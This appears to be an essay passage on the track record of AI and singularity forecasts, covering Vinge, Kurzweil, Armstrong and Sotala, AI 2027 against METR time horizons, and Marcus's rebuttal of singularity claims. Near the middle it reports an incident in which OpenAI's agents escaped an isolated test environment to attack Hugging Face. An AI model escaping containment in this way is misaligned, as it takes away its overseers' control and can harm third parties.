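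Vinge based his prediction largely on the progress of computer hardware, although nobody knew how much hardware a mind required. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the power of the human brain, while others suspected the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If the largest computers doubled in power every two years, the first gap would close in about 2012 and the second in about 2058.

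Vinge also wrote that if his prediction failed, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This didn't happen, but its absence only weakly supports his date, because he considered hardware a condition for superhuman intelligence and also expected the software to need many false starts.

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Whether he is right may depend on the test's rules, since fooling a stranger for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert for hours. He expects the singularity in 2045. Fisher and Severini explain that he means the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, so superhuman AI that remained separate from people would not fulfil this prediction.

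### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 95 dated predictions to test the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. They also found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

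The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, was an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had apparently misread a column in a spreadsheet. It recorded how people arrived at a prediction and not whether they were experts, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's background:

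| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on human-level AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though the data are sparse. They may know more about the subject, or people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

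The predicted date of AI seems to have moved later for forecasters as a group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. If forecasters had all predicted the same date, that number would have fallen by one each year, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the data, so this is weak evidence about the long run.

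Muehlhauser questions the popular story that experts have been predicting AI in 20 years since the 1950s. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialised knowledge to narrow tasks. About 70% of the predictions in the collection he examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

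The record contains a cluster of failed predictions from one generation and a later set that is mostly unresolved. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, the median predicted date at which AI becomes more likely than not is 2037.

Some of the famous early predictions that are said to have failed are also doubtful examples. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

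Individual forecasters also differ in how their predicted dates have changed. Good moved his date back by more than a year for each year that passed. Moravec moved his back until the mid-1980s and then kept it near 2030. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for many years.

### Checking AI 2027 early

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included forecasts that we can check before its main events are due. According to Naam, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and that by the end of 2027 it would complete tasks that take more than a year. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts, but Naam says it still projects a singularity fairly soon.

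On METR's tests, the scenario is behind schedule. METR puts the 50% time horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If the scenario's "months" means three working months, or about 500 hours, AI has reached less than a tenth of the predicted length. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently found, it would reach 500 hours in about 13 months. Requiring a success rate above 50% would make the shortfall larger.

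Naam argues that the scenario is much further from what AI does in practice. In company records, AI completes 80% of tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for faulty tools and unclear instructions. He concludes that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The scenario allowed for some gap, because experts may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but that would explain only part of it.

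A factor of 100 is just under seven doublings. If AI's time horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it has on METR's tests, the scenario would be about two years late, a modest error for a forecast of this kind. If it doubled once a year, the scenario would be almost seven years late. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies, so the gap is widening. But a few months of records from one company are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI.

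### Claims that the singularity is already here

Some people say there is nothing left to predict. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, both claimed that the singularity had arrived or begun. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects that neither has said what he means by the word, and tries several possible definitions:

- If the singularity means technology that grows beyond human control, people can still switch AI off.
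- If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, that has not happened.
- If it means a future that nobody can foresee, he doesn't think we are there yet.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI would have to outdo people at everything. By Marcus's count, it can do at most two of the ten tasks in a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Marcus's objection about definitions is sound, because no observation could prove an undefined claim wrong. His reasons for dismissing the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, are weaker. He points out that a person had started the test and that OpenAI had not switched on its usual safeguards, but the isolation was itself a safeguard, and it failed. The attack shows that a company can temporarily lose control of its agents, which is still far from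 losing control of technological progress.

Marcus also points to companies that cut jobs because of AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence against AI being able to do every job, but it is less relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

He forecasts that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade. Vinge would be surprised if it arrived after 2030, so one of them will probably be clearly wrong within about four years.

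### Forecasts of slow progress

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, according to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the most sceptical answer, which was also the most common, has held up best.

Recent sceptics have a worse record. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters who have been accurate in the past, reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

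But an expert who underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about AI's wider effects. If Naam's figures are accurate, models can do much better on benchmarks than in real research. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating how much work AI would do by now.

Forecasters who fitted S-curves put the end of fast growth too early. Examples are Price's midpoint for the growth of science, Modis's ceiling for transistors and the February 2026 forecast for AI's time horizons.

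Predictions of slowdown can have a problem similar to that of milestone lists, which tend to put a singularity close to the time of writing. A few slightly low readings at the end of a series that is still growing can make it look as if growth has just started to slow.

Even believers in rapid progress were sometimes too cautious. Solomonoff expected the price of computing to fall more slowly than it did. Moravec estimated in the mid-1980s that it would take until 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second. In 2022, the RTX 4090 graphics card could perform eight times as many for less than a sixth of the price.

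Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined predictions from both camps, including Kurzweil's and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. One reason may be that explicit assumptions can be checked. Solomonoff's equations gave a poor date, but because he wrote down every assumption, we can tell which ones were wrong.

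Forecasters can avoid being wrong by being vague, but this makes their forecasts useless. In 1977, for example, McCarthy said AI would take between five and 500 years. Sceptics who say only that progress will slow at some point also avoid being wrong by being vague.

### What the failures are evidence of

Because no singularity has happened, every singularity forecast whose date has passed has failed. The list of failures would be the same today whether the first singularity was two years away or impossible.

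The failures are still evidence about the methods. Suppose we think a method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method's forecasts come true 80% of the time, and a bad method's 10% of the time. The chance that the method's next forecast comes true is then 45%. After three failures, the chance drops to 11%, because the method is almost certainly bad. Further failures can't take it below 10%, the chance that even a bad method gives the right date.

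The failures must also be independent to count for this much. Good based all four of his dates on one line of reasoning, so they are closer to one failure than to four.

The old failed predictions are very weak evidence about a feedback loop in which AI does the research. No machine was doing AI research in 1921, and none was doing much of it in 1978. Whether people believed that automated research would cause an explosion or that its effect would soon fade, they should have expected nothing unusual before research was automated, so the uneventful years don't favour either view.

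The record matters more for claims about when that loop will start. I. J. Good thought in 1962 that machines might be designing better machines by 1978, and he was wrong by decades. Forecasters who now expect AI to take over all AI research within a year or two are making the same kind of prediction, so we should be cautious about their dates even if their account of what happens next is sound.

They have better evidence than Good had. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal records, guesses that AI accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account, because METR is fairly confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster. If the economists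 are right, much of the recent trend depends on how long companies can keep raising their budgets, and anyone who extends the trend without checking this is relying on the same kind of curve-fitting that failed before.
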